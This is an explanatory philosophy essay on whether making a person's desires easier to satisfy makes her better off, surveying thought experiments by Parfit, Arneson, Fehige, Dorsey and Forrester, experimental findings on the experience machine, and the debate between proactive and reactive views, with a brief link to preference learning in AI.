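# Whether making desires easier to satisfy makes a person better off, and what follows for learning human preferences

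## What is well-being, and what are the two ways of satisfying a desire?

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. It covers more than health, and it differs from moral goodness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* points out, giving to charity may be admirable, but whether it is also good for the giver is a separate question. One leading account holds that people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. Economists rely on this idea when they measure welfare by what people choose, and in practice so do engineers who train computer systems on people's choices and ratings.

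If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a person can become better off in two ways. The world can change to include what they want, or their wants can change to fit the world as it is. A cellist who longs for a seat in an orchestra may win one, or she may come to love the teaching she already does. In both cases she ends up wanting what she has. Many people feel that one of these changes would do her more good than the other, but it is harder than it looks to explain why.

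### Three theories of what is good for a person

Philosophers usually follow Parfit's (1984) *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* in sorting theories of well-being into three kinds. According to hedonism, pleasure is good for a person and pain is bad. According to the desire-satisfaction theory, getting what they want is good for a person and not getting it is bad. According to the objective-list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. Parfit's candidates include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent.

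In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick described a case in which hedonism and the desire-satisfaction theory can disagree. He imagined an "experience machine" that gives its user any experience they like, such as the experience of writing a great novel, without the user knowing that it isn't real. A hedonist has trouble finding anything wrong with a life on the machine. A desire theorist can object that the user wanted to write a great novel, not just to have the experience of writing one, and no novel exists.

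Another standard example shows how the desire-satisfaction theory and the objective-list theory differ. A gifted mathematician, fully informed about her options, wants above all to count the blades of grass on various lawns, and does so. On the desire-satisfaction theory, her life may be going as well as it could. An objective-list theorist would say that she is missing things that would be good for her, such as mathematical achievement, and that she is worse off without them even though they don't interest her.

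A change in what a person wants therefore affects her well-being differently on each of the three theories. On the objective-list theory, it adds nothing directly unless the list includes getting what one wants. On hedonism, it helps only if it leads to more pleasure or less pain. Parfit, however, denies that pleasures have any distinctive feeling in common. In his view, quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy are both pleasures because people want these experiences while they are having them. If he is right, making someone want an experience she is already having turns it into a pleasure, so the puzzle about changed wants arises for hedonism too.

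The puzzle is hardest for the desire-satisfaction theory, though, because on that theory well-being consists entirely in the world matching a person's desires. The theory is attractive because, as Heathwood observes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a survey of the view and its critics, it is hard to believe we could benefit someone by giving her things she does not care about and never will. But a cellist who has come to love teaching does care about it, so she passes that test as well as a cellist who has won her orchestra seat. Critics of the theory argue that people want to write a great novel because they think it a good thing to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is implausible that the novel should be good for them because they want it. On the critics' view, replacing one desire with another leaves open whether the new object is worth as much as the old one.

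### What it takes to satisfy a desire

In this debate, "satisfied" describes a relation between a desire and the facts, rather than a feeling as in everyday speech. Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, states what she calls the standard view: a desire that *p* is satisfied if and only if *p* is the case, where *p* stands for whatever the person wants. A novelist who wrongly believes that her book has won a prize may feel satisfied, but her desire to win is frustrated. If the book has won and she hasn't heard yet, her desire is satisfied even though she doesn't yet feel satisfied about winning.

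The desire theory has odd results if it counts every desire. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever learning of it. It seems wrong that the recovery made Parfit's own life go better. He responds by considering a theory that counts only desires about one's own life. Heathwood considers counting only the desires whose satisfaction the person is aware of. This deals with the stranger, but it also implies that a husband's undiscovered affair does his wife no harm, however much she wanted him to be faithful. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, a paper on this part of the theory, separates two choices a desire theorist has to make. The first is whether people must know or believe that they have got what they wanted in order to benefit from it,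 and the second is when the benefit arrives.

None of these refinements makes the theory about feelings. Even where awareness is necessary, what the person wants must also actually happen. Cheering the cellist up about her failed auditions uses neither of the two ways of satisfying a desire, because she still wants the seat and doesn't have it.

A basic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. Heathwood gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on her coming trip. The snow falls, but she has had to cancel the trip, so getting the snow she wanted does her no good. The usual solution is a further restriction that counts only basic desires. Heathwood notes that this restriction can also be disputed. A father may want to see top marks on his son's report card purely as a means to something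 else, and it still seems good for him when he sees them.

The restriction excludes many harmless changes in desire. Suppose a commuter used to want to take the train but now wants to take the bus because it has become quicker. She has changed her mind about means, but she still wants the same thing for its own sake, say an evening at home with her family. The hard cases are those in which one basic desire replaces another.

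### A simple score, and two ways to raise it

Most desire theorists agree that it does a person more good to satisfy a strong desire than a weak one, and that frustrating a strong desire does more harm. Parfit describes the simplest way to add this up. Give each satisfied desire a positive number and each frustrated desire a negative number, with the size set by the intensity of the desire, and take the total:

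score = (sum of the strengths of satisfied desires) − (sum of the strengths of frustrated desires)

The choice of unit doesn't matter, because doubling every number leaves the ranking of lives unchanged. The sum does assume that we can compare the strengths of different desires, a large assumption that we accept for now.

Suppose the cellist has two basic desires. Desire A, with strength 6, is to live near her sister, and she does. Desire B, with strength 4, is to play in an orchestra, but none will hire her. Her score is 6 − 4 = +2. Now an orchestra offers her a seat. Desire B goes from frustrated to satisfied, and her score rises to 6 + 4 = +10.

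Suppose instead that no offer comes and her desires change. She stops wanting to play in an orchestra and starts wanting to teach the cello to children for its own sake, which she has been doing all along to pay the rent. This new desire, C, has strength 4. If desire B no longer counts once it has gone, the score is again 6 + 4 = +10.

| What happens | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 6 − 4 | +2 |
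| An orchestra hires her (B satisfied) | 6 + 4 | +10 |
| C replaces B, and B no longer counts | 6 + 4 | +10 |
| C replaces B, and B still counts as frustrated | 6 + 4 − 4 | +6 |
| B disappears and nothing replaces it | 6 | +6 |

The last two rows break down the gain of 8 from changing her wants. Half comes from removing a frustrated desire and half from adding a satisfied one, and a person could accept either half while doubting the other. Changing her wants can also score higher than hiring her. If desire C had strength 5, the change would bring her to +11, one point more than getting the job.

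The same is true of more ordinary desires. Suppose someone wants wine but has only beer. Somebody could bring her wine, or her taste could change so that she wants beer as strongly as she used to want wine. On the simple theory, both outcomes are equally good for her, because either way she has the drink she wants, and how she came to want it doesn't matter.

The tie depends on the assumption that the old desire stops counting, and desire theorists disagree about that. Heathwood imagines wanting for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, then becoming strongly averse to it as the day approaches. Plausibly he should stay on the ground, however long he held the old desire, which suggests ignoring past desires. But people also honour what the dead wanted done with their remains, and if they do it for the sake of the dead, some past desires still count. One proposal is to ignore only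 those desires that people want satisfied on condition that they still have them when the time comes. The skydiving wish looks like one of these. The cellist's ambition might be another, or it might be a commitment she would be appalled to imagine losing. The simple score doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

This arithmetic leaves out the side effects of changing what a person wants. In Heathwood's example, a man badly wants a slice of cherry pie but has, without knowing it, developed a severe allergy to cherries. Getting the pie may be good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because the resulting illness frustrates many of his other desires. Similarly, if the cellist's wants changed, she might lose friends who shared her ambition, or gain free evenings, and a full comparison would have to count every desire affected.

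Adding up separate desires is also only one way to build the theory. Parfit prefers to look at what a person wants for their life as a whole. He compares fifty superb years with an endless life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we simply add, the endless life eventually comes out better, because enough of its days will outweigh any finite total. Parfit does not believe it would be the better life, and he expects that he would prefer the fifty years whichever life he led. On this approach, the cellist's separate desires matter less than how she views the two lives as wholes, and she may prefer the one that contains less satisfaction.

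### Being better off, having a reason, and being allowed to interfere

Even if the change from B to C would leave the cellist better off, we can still ask whether she has reason to choose it and whether anyone else may bring it about without her consent. Discussions of changed desires often treat these three questions as one.

People sometimes knowingly do what is worse for themselves. Heathwood quotes the philosopher Robert Adams on people who tell the truth because they love truthfulness, even when it harms them greatly and benefits nobody. The cellist could agree that she would be better off if she were content with teaching and still, out of loyalty to the music, refuse to change what she wants. Conversely, a parent might have excellent reason to drop an ambition for the children's sake and be worse off for it.

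Some philosophers do tie reasons closely to well-being. Heathwood sets out an argument that a person's interest must consist in satisfying her desires, because she has reason only to satisfy her desires and always has some reason to do what is in her own interest. This gives some support to the desire-satisfaction theory in general, but it fits less well with cases where desires change. Any reason the cellist has today must come from the desires she has today, and she does not yet want to teach for its own sake. Unless she also wants her own future good, or wants to be free of her frustration, she could have no reason to take an available gain of 8 points.

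The Stanford Encyclopedia entry stresses that no theory of well-being has direct moral implications by itself. A person can believe that some ways of living are better than others, whatever people want, and still believe that nobody may push anyone towards the better ones. So a doctor or a company able to swap the cellist's desires while she slept would need to justify doing it with an argument about what people may do to one another, which the table above does not provide.

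Keeping the questions apart also affects how we should interpret our reactions to imagined cases. If we are repelled by the thought of someone secretly rewriting the cellist's ambitions, we may be reacting to the secrecy and the intrusion, in which case our reaction is weak evidence that she ends up worse off. A better test would be a case where her desires shift without anyone changing them, or where she chooses the change herself, knowing fully what it involves.

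### Preferences as something to measure

The desire-satisfaction theory owes much of its influence to the fact that choices are easier to observe than feelings. Pleasure and pain are hard to observe and even harder to compare between people, so economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from people's choices. They used these choices to build utility functions, which assign higher numbers to the options a person prefers. Preference learning in computing works similarly. A system infers what people want from their choices, ratings or other behaviour, often by learning a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome and that the system then tries to maximise. To train a chatbot this way, for instance, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a rule that gives the preferred answers higher numbers, and adjust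 the chatbot until its answers earn high numbers too. Such a number can rise for the same two reasons as the cellist's score. When listeners skip fewer of the songs that a music service plays them, the service may have got better at finding what they like, or they may have come to like what it plays. The number of skips falls in both cases, so a system that learns only from that number cannot distinguish between them.

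## Would a pill that makes your desires easier to satisfy be good for you?

Philosophers have imagined various drugs and machines that change what a person wants. In nearly all of these cases, she ends up with more satisfied desires than she would otherwise have had, yet many readers feel that she has gained nothing or lost a great deal. The cases differ in what she gives up and what she comes to want, so a reply that addresses one case often doesn't address another.

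### The drugs and machines

In 1984, Parfit imagined telling someone who accepts the simple desire theory that he is about to make her life go better, and then injecting her with an addictive drug. She now wakes each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, though it would become very painful if she left it unsatisfied for an hour. Parfit gives her a lifetime supply, so this never happens. The injection gives her no pleasure, and she spends the rest of each day as she did before. She always regrets being an addict, but this regret is weaker than her desire for the drug. Suppose the morning desire has strength 9 and the regret has strength 2. If we count each morning separately, every day on the drug adds 9 − 2 = 7 to her score, and ten thousand days add 70,000, but Parfit does not believe that he would have done her any good.

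Two years earlier, John Rawls had described the sort of person who would take any such drug. If well-being is overall satisfaction, measured on a scale that everyone shares, then a sensible person should be ready to adopt new convictions and drop old loyalties whenever she expects that to make her more satisfied overall. Rawls called such people "bare persons". Parfit's addict keeps her old life and gains one extra desire, whereas a bare person would give up any part of her life, including her marriage, for greater overall satisfaction. It is doubtful whether such a person is really attached to anything.

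In Christoph Fehige's 1998 example, Kate takes a pill that makes her wish that the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House were red, and somebody paints it red. She has no regrets, and the new desire doesn't get in the way of her older ones. Fehige still thinks that this has done her no good, and he defends a general rule against counting desires that we create in order to satisfy them.

In a 2006 thought experiment, Richard Arneson imagines that he cares most about his marriage to Sam, his close ties to family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would erase these desires at once and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He is assured that if he takes it, he will get more of what he wants over his lifetime.

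Dale Dorsey (2019) describes Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and would pass the remaining tests if she took them. She could instead take a pill that would make her permanently prefer to stay a highly regarded pilot on Earth. Both careers are respectable, and she doesn't need the pill to avoid disappointment. Dorsey thinks taking it would be imprudent.

Forrester's *The Desire Machine* (2024) describes the most sweeping case. A machine performs minor neurosurgery that makes a person want everything that actually happens. She leaves the machine and lives in the real world, approving of all of it, so her experiences are uniformly positive. She also loses any motivation to change things and sinks into lethargy. Forrester designed the case as the reverse of Nozick's experience machine, which fits a simulated world to its user's desires. The desire machine's user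 really does get everything she wants, without any simulation, so the desire theorist's objection to Nozick's machine does not apply.

In another variant of Arneson's story, the pill leaves him wanting only to learn about the world. He still loses Sam, his friends, philosophy and the mountain bike, but he lives modestly and happily and spends his time reading science. Some easy explanations of our unease don't apply, because Arneson was already happy and would have stayed happy without the pill, the pill makes him happier still by any subjective measure, and he has no false beliefs about what he is doing. Most people respect his new aim, so the case tests the suspicion that we object only to the television.

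### The argument, and where one can resist it

We can state the common argument against the desire-satisfaction theory in five steps.

1. If the theory is true, then of two lives a person might lead, the better one for her is the one with the greater balance of satisfied over frustrated basic desires, weighted by strength.
2. The life she would lead after taking the pill has the greater balance.
3. So if the theory is true, she would be better off taking the pill.
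4. She would not be better off taking the pill.
5. So the theory is false.

The second premise is hard to dispute, since whoever invents the pill stipulates it. The theory Heathwood (2005) defends in *The Problem of Defective Desires* doesn't let him reject it. His theory requires concurrence, meaning that a desire counts as satisfied only if its object obtains while the person still has the desire. This deals well with many desires that other people plant in us. A sleepless viewer of infomercials may long for a vacuum-powered haircutting device but no longer want it when it arrives, in which case he gains nothing from getting it. But if he is delighted when it arrives and stays pleased with it, Heathwood holds that he is better off, whatever we think of the marketing. The desires that Arneson's pill produces never fade, so they pass the same test. The pill taker's desire to be with Sam is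 gone, and under concurrence a desire that no longer exists can't still be frustrated.

That leaves the first and fourth premises. Someone who rejects the first can restrict the theory, for example by saying that created desires don't count or that only autonomously formed desires do. Someone who rejects the fourth accepts that the pill is good for its taker and tries to explain why it seems otherwise. The fourth premise is only about well-being, so it isn't supported by the thought that Arneson owes it to Sam to refuse, or that nobody may drug him against his will.

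### Wanting something and finding it appealing

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, answers Parfit by narrowing what counts as a desire. He distinguishes a behavioural sense of the word, in which we want whatever we voluntarily try to get, from a sense in which we want only what genuinely attracts us. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Justin Gosling, a man longing for a country walk gets a note from a depressed acquaintance and goes, with a sinking heart, to cheer him up. The man chose the visit freely, so in the behavioural sense he wanted it more than the walk, but it held no appeal for him.

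Heathwood argues that only attraction matters for well-being. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees switched off, and could not see how this gave him any reason to do so. Parfit's addict seems to be in the same position. Something drives her to inject the drug each morning, but she doesn't look forward to it. If so, she never gained the 9 points a day, and the drug adds only the regret to her life.

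Parfit does not say whether the drug appeals to her. If it does, Heathwood accepts that it benefits her, even if she wishes she were free of it. He thinks the word "addictive" prejudices us. Addiction normally means a compulsion that interferes with work, relationships or health, and Parfit has removed all of that from his example. Giving her the drug is then more like introducing her to a new food or hobby that she comes to love, which we usually regard as doing her a favor.

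This second reading is hard to reconcile with Parfit's description if Heathwood is right about pleasure. Heathwood holds that someone who is attracted to a thing, and believes she is getting it, takes pleasure in it. An addict who was attracted to her injections would therefore enjoy them, but Parfit stipulates that she doesn't. So the drug in the original story is worthless to her, and a story in which she enjoyed the drug every morning with no ill effects would be a much weaker objection to the theory.

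With this restriction, the theory implies that a being that plays chess to win, but finds nothing appealing and would not mind losing, gains nothing from winning. Heathwood accepts this result and suspects that nothing could benefit such a being. He points out that Mr Spock from *Star Trek*, whom some readers may see as a counterexample, does care about things.

These points don't apply to the other pills. Arneson is enthusiastic about television after taking his pill, and the user of the desire machine delights in whatever happens. Kate's case depends on details that Fehige leaves open. If the pill merely disposes her to vote for red trees, Heathwood can ignore the resulting desire, but if the thought of the tree thrills her, he has to count it. His only remaining reply in all these cases is the comparison to a hobby, which is less persuasive here than it was for the drug. Unlike a new hobby,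 which leaves the rest of a person's life in place, Arneson's pill ends a marriage.

### Appealing to the rest of what a person wants

Parfit proposed judging how well off a person is by her global desires, meaning what she wants for her life as a whole. The addict wants the drug every morning, but she does not want an addict's life, so on this theory Parfit has not made her better off. Heathwood objects that this kind of theory mishandles self-sacrifice. Suppose you divert a runaway trolley onto yourself to save five strangers. You preferred that outcome to the alternative, so the theory seems to imply that dying was in your own interest. Pills are also a problem for the theory, because a drug can alter global desires as easily as local ones. After taking his pill, Arneson would compare the two lives open to him and prefer, on the whole, the one with the television.

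A subjectivist, who thinks that nothing is good for a person independently of her attitudes, might appeal to coherence instead. Desires can conflict, as when someone wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it, and it seems reasonable to revise them to reduce the conflict. Sensible changes would then be modest and based on the desires a person already has, which the desire machine ignores.

Forrester rejects this reply. Requiring coherence rules out too much, because an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of those she had at five, and growing up was not a mistake. It also permits too much, since a person with no desires at all is perfectly coherent, and Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other wishes. New observations keep our beliefs tied to the world as we revise them, but Forrester sees nothing that does the same for desires. The most damaging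 objection, which concerns the fourth premise, is that coherence could show at most that a person shouldn't enter the machine. Once she comes out, she has more satisfied desires than she ever had, so a desire theorist would still have to call her better off.

### Is the trouble that the new aims are worthless?

Arneson gives a simpler explanation, that we resist his pill because we think casual sex, sermons, mindless work and television are not worth much, and that a life full of them is a poor substitute for a marriage and philosophy. A subjectivist can't say this, because if what is good for Arneson depends on what he wants, then once the pill makes him want television above everything, television is what is good for him. The subjectivist can object that he doesn't want it before he takes the pill, but that would be equally true of any pill that gave him new desires, including one that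 led to a splendid life.

We can check the diagnosis by considering a pill that makes desires harder to satisfy. Suppose the woman who wants only to count blades of grass takes a pill that makes her love mathematics, which she then does well. Many people who would refuse Arneson's pill would be glad to see her take this one. Heathwood lists "poorly cultivated desires", such as a preference for Muzak over Mozart, among the standard objections to his theory. Parents similarly put effort into educating their children to have better tastes, although a taste for Muzak would be easier to satisfy.

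Arneson's diagnosis also fits Kate, since nobody thinks the colour of a distant tree is worth caring about. It fits Faith less well, because flying for the Air Force is a worthwhile career, perhaps as worthwhile as space travel, yet Dorsey still thinks Faith would do better to keep her ambition and fulfil it.

### Theories on which the worth of an aim counts

An objective-list theorist can consistently accept Arneson's diagnosis. Love, friendship and intellectual achievement are on most lists, and watching television is not, so the pill makes the person who takes it worse off, however much he enjoys the result. Parfit's drug and Kate's pill give no one any of the goods on the list. The desire machine also does harm on this theory, because a lethargic person stops learning, making things and looking after her friends.

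Hybrid theories combine the two ideas. In the version Parfit sketched, a good life involves both having things that are worth having and wanting them, and neither part has much value without the other. Hybrid theories imply much the same judgements about the pills as the objective-list theory does, except that some pills would do a great deal of good by changing what people want. The cellist who teaches only to pay the rent is already doing something worthwhile, and if she came to love it, a hybrid theorist could say that she had gained the missing part. Even the desire machine might bring some benefits of this kind, by making people care about good things they had stopped noticing.

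Forrester reaches a similar place from the side of the desire theory. Fear is fitting if its object could harm you, and belief is fitting if its object is true. Forrester proposes that desires also represent their objects in a certain way, namely as good, and are more or less fitting depending on how desirable those objects are. A satisfied desire then adds more to well-being the more fitting it is:

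well-being = sum, over satisfied desires, of (strength × fittingness)

Suppose Arneson's present desires have a total strength of 20 and an average fittingness of 0.9, which gives him 18 points. The pill raises the total strength to 30 but lowers the average fittingness to 0.2, which leaves him with 6. He should refuse it, even though he would gain 10 points on the simple theory.

On the same numbers, Arneson would again be better off if the pill raised the total strength above 90. This is a weakness in Forrester's view, which holds only that an unfitting desire counts for less, not that it must count for nothing, so a powerful enough pill could make up the difference. The desire machine is the extreme case, because it gives its user a desire for everything that happens. Forrester says that a desire for the world's injustices could not add to the user's well-being even when satisfied, and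 that wanting everything to stay as it is makes her complacent, which is also unfitting. But most events, such as a particular sparrow landing on a particular gutter, are neither just nor unjust. If her desires for these events are even slightly fitting, there are so many of them that together they could still make her better off. To rule this out for certain, Forrester needs nearly all of these desires to have a fittingness of zero, or some further limit on how they add up.

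As Forrester acknowledges, this theory gives up pure subjectivism, but it is still partly subjective. What is fitting to want can differ between creatures. Dog food, for example, is desirable for a dog but not for its owner. The theory also keeps the idea that made desire theories attractive, which is that nothing benefits a person unless she wants it.

A hedonist can easily answer two cases that trouble the simple desire theorist. Parfit's injections bring no pleasure and so add nothing, and the red tree adds nothing unless Kate hears about it and is glad. But a hedonist would also recommend the swap that Arneson contemplates if it would bring him more pleasure, and would certainly recommend the desire machine.

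Desire theorists have usually thought that Nozick's experience machine is less of a problem for them than for hedonists. Lowe and Stenberg (2017) question this in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* by asking whether someone who accepts the desire theory should want to form a desire to plug in. If you took a pill that made you care only about your own experiences and then entered the machine, you would get everything you wanted. According to the desire theory, your situation could not be bad. The table gives the judgements for each case.

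| Case | Simple desire theory | Only genuine attraction counts | Hedonism | Objective-list and hybrid theories | Weighting by fittingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's drug | Better off | No gain from a mere urge | No gain | No gain | Little or no gain |
| Kate and the red tree | Better off | Better off if the tree delights her | No gain unless she enjoys it | No gain | Little or no gain |
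| Arneson's television pill | Better off | Better off | Better off if it brings more pleasure | Worse off | Worse off, unless the new desires are strong enough |
| The desire machine | Better off | Better off | Better off | Worse off, mainly because of the lethargy | Worse off, if nearly all the new desires are unfitting |
| The pill that leads to science | Better off | Better off | Better off | Depends on how knowledge compares with love | Depends on the same comparison |

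### A pill with a worthy aim

The last row is the hard case for anyone who appeals to worth. Knowledge is on almost every objective list, and if any desire is fitting, the desire to understand the world is. Yet it is natural to think Arneson would make a terrible mistake if he left Sam for a life of happy reading.

A list theorist can reply that love and friendship are on the list too, and Arneson gives up both, so the case controls for less than it seems to. Suppose instead that the pill leads Arneson to start a new family in another country, love them as much as he now loves the old one, make good new friends and take up work as valuable as philosophy. According to the list theory, he then loses nothing, and if the pill also makes him a little happier, he gains. Anyone who still thinks he should refuse the pill needs an explanation that doesn't depend on the worth of his new aims.

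Rawls's bare person suggests a reason to refuse the pill. Arneson loves Sam, and an equally lovable person could not take Sam's place. A theory that compares only totals has to treat the two families as interchangeable. Forrester could reply that what is fitting to want depends on who you are, and that after years together it is fitting for Arneson to want a life with Sam but not with strangers. That would count against the pill only for a while, because twenty years later he would have a history with the new family too.

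One might also say that the person who wakes up after the pill is no longer Arneson, so someone else gets the benefit. This is most plausible in the most extreme cases. People fall out of love, change careers and move abroad without becoming someone else, and we can suppose the pill preserves Arneson's memories, intelligence and temperament. At most he has changed in part, and the question is then how large a gain would make up for that.

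A third possibility is that the two lives are too different to compare. Arneson points out that if this were so, and we found out that a friend had swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. The accident makes this a useful test, since nobody has manipulated the friend and he has betrayed no one on purpose. Most people would probably be sad. Some of the sadness would be for Sam and some for themselves, but it is hard to believe that none of it would be for the friend.

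The desire theorist can still reject the fourth premise. Arneson may care more about being satisfied than about anything in particular, in which case he could take the pill without giving up anything he values more. If he doesn't, the theorist can say that his loyalty to Sam is admirable but leaves him somewhat worse off, as loyalty often does. A happily married man may find it odd to learn that he is sacrificing his own good by staying married, but the sacrifice is small because he was already doing well.

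### How far to trust the reaction

The fourth premise rests on readers' reactions, and experiments have shown that reactions to such cases shift with details that ought not to matter. Most of this work concerns Nozick's experience machine. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 71% of people turned down a short version of the offer, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the original version to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 (84%) chose reality.

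Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were holding on to the life they believed they had, which psychologists call status quo bias. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he reversed the offer. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and asked whether they would unplug. He told a third of them nothing about their real lives, and 54% chose to leave the machine. He told another third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and half chose to leave. He told the rest that they were inmates of a maximum-security prison, and only 3 of those 24 chose to leave.

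If contact with reality mattered to people as much as their answers to Nozick suggest, far more of the students who knew nothing about their real lives should have left the machine. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, names risk aversion as another influence alongside status quo bias. However, the groups were small, and 54% of 24 students is only 13 people. Weijers reports this criticism from Basil Smith (2011), who added that the reversed story treats relationships differently from the original. A person who unplugs in De Brigard's version loses everyone she knows. In a version that stressed how unfamiliar real life would be, 59% of De Brigard's students stayed in the machine, as did 71% of a more varied sample Smith recruited in two countries.

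Weijers tried to remove the biases from the original story one at a time. Removing distracting details lowered the share of students who preferred reality by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger called Boris should do, instead of what the students would do themselves, lowered it by another 12. In the last version, Boris has already spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, so neither is the status quo. That change lowered the share by 12 more, to about 44%. Weijers concludes that the revised case gives no strong evidence for or against theories such as hedonism.

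Many people also disregard parts of the story when they answer. Among those who refused to plug in, Weijers found that 34% had set aside some part of the set-up, for instance by worrying that the machine might not work as described. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Löhr (2018) in which failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople. These figures depend on what researchers count as a failure, however. Weijers included students who called the machine unnatural, and the encyclopedia objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

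These findings apply to desire pills only indirectly, because the pills leave people in contact with reality and most of the experiments recorded what people would choose, which may differ from what they think would be good for them. But readers of the pill stories also have to imagine a drastic change from a familiar life and believe guarantees that nobody could give, such as a lifetime's supply of a drug with no side effects. Someone who says that Parfit's addict is worse off may be imagining that the supply will run out.

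De Brigard's reversal also applies to pills. Suppose you learn that somebody slipped you a pill like Arneson's when you were twenty. Before that you cared about quite different people and projects, and an antidote would bring the old desires back and leave you slightly more satisfied over your lifetime. You can easily imagine refusing the antidote as firmly as Arneson refuses the pill. Both refusals could be status quo bias, but this is harder to prove for desires than for the machine, because part of loving Sam is being unwilling to exchange him for someone with a better score, whereas preferring a house merely because you already live in it looks like a mistake.

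People's answers also depend on the form of the offer. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that would make people's experiences more pleasant, acceptance rose from 29% to about half. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) dealt more directly with changing the self, reporting four studies that asked young, healthy people about drugs that would improve various abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than traits like memory. Social comfort is worth having, so Arneson's diagnosis does not explain their reluctance. But when an advertising slogan presented the drug as enabling people to be who they are, instead of improving on who they are, participants no longer preferred the drugs for less fundamental traits. The drug would have had the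 same effect under either slogan, which casts doubt on rejecting Arneson's pill because of a feeling that it would turn you into someone else.

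## Does giving someone a new, satisfied desire benefit them?

Rawls's complaint about bare persons assumes that a desire theorist wants people to have as much satisfaction as possible, whatever desires it comes from. The political philosopher Brian Barry thought this was a misreading (*Utilitarianism and Preference Change*, 1989). On his view, the good consists in satisfying the wants a person actually has, and someone who believes this has no reason to trade her loyalties for others that are easier to satisfy.

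Barry mentions a film comedy in which a failed songwriter makes a pact with the Devil for success. The Devil puts him in the body of a famous rock star, while another man moves into his old house and lives with his wife. The songwriter protests that he didn't bargain for this, and Barry agrees, because the man wanted his own life with hit songs. The complaint also makes sense on the simple score, since the songwriter still wants his old life and has lost it. But if the Devil had also made him stop missing it, the deal would count as a success on the simple score, and Barry could still say that the man never got what he asked for.

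Barry sums up this position by adapting a slogan from population ethics, the study of how to value bringing people into existence. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Barry's version is that we favour making desires satisfied but are neutral about making satisfied desires.

Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, names the two sides. The proactive view is that gaining a new satisfied desire directly benefits a person, while the reactive view is that only the satisfaction of desires she already has can benefit her. Both sides accept that a new desire can benefit someone indirectly, through its effects. For example, a man who wants to be healthy is better off for acquiring a taste for running, even if the taste is worth nothing in itself.

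### The case for the proactive view

Heathwood defended Parfit's drug by comparing it to a new hobby or dish, and this comparison is the most familiar argument for the proactive view. Suppose you take a friend climbing, which she had no desire to try before, and it becomes her hobby. A defender of the reactive view can answer that she already wanted to enjoy herself and spend time with friends, and that climbing serves those older desires. This answer works for many hobbies, but it treats climbing as valuable only as a means to fun and company, and she may come to care about climbing for its own sake.

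That answer is harder to give for a person with hardly any desires. *Trivially Satisfied Desires* (Hemmerich, 2023) describes Anna, whose depression has taken away all her desires except the desire to lie in bed all day, which she does. She has no frustrated desire that anyone could satisfy. It seems obvious that she would be better off if she began to care about things again and got some of them, but this is hard to explain on the reactive view. In real life, a depressed person usually wants the depression to end, so recovery would satisfy a desire she already has. Anna doesn't have that desire, yet she still seems badly off.

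Dietz also argues from the badness of death. We usually think an early death is bad because of the good things the person would otherwise have had. A newborn has no desires about adulthood, a carefree teenager may have few about middle age, and a heartbroken lover may for the moment want nothing from the future. Most of what would make their later lives good is the satisfaction of desires they haven't formed yet. On the proactive view, death deprives them of all that, while on the reactive view it deprives them of very little, which is hard to accept in the case of the newborn.

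Giving someone a craving she can never satisfy seems to harm her, so by symmetry one would expect giving her a new, satisfied desire to benefit her. Defenders of the reactive view can deny the symmetry, much as many people in population ethics think we must not create miserable people but have no duty to create happy ones. They then have to explain why frustrated and satisfied desires differ in this way, and philosophers have found the parallel asymmetry in population ethics difficult to explain.

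### The case for the reactive view

The usual evidence for the reactive view comes from Parfit, Fehige and Arneson's examples about pills, but the view also has support that doesn't depend on unusual cases. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is something for the world to fit, a difference philosophers call direction of fit. If you believed that your neighbour's shed was green and painted it green to make your belief true, you would have misunderstood what beliefs are for. Dietz suggests that a person who makes herself want what she already has is cheating in a similar way.

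The analogy supports less than it seems to. If you paint the shed to match your belief about its colour, your belief becomes just as true as if you had checked the colour first, even though you went about getting a true belief in the wrong way. Similarly, direction of fit could show that changing one's desires is a strange way to pursue satisfaction without showing that the resulting satisfaction is worthless.

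The philosopher Connie Rosati holds that whatever is good for a person must suit her. Hypnosis or religious indoctrination could make her care about things that are alien to her now. She would then match those things, but only because someone had altered her to do so. This explains why the worth of a new aim doesn't always settle whether it benefits the person who is given it. A life of reading science might be excellent for someone else but not suit Arneson.

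A further argument against the proactive view comes from Dietz, who points out that it treats satisfaction much as an objective-list theory treats knowledge. It counts having a satisfied desire as good for you even if you don't want to be in that state. The proactive view implies that the cellist who doesn't want new desires is missing out, just as the list theory implies that the woman who counts blades of grass is missing out on mathematics. This should trouble anyone who adopted the desire theory to avoid telling people what they ought to want.

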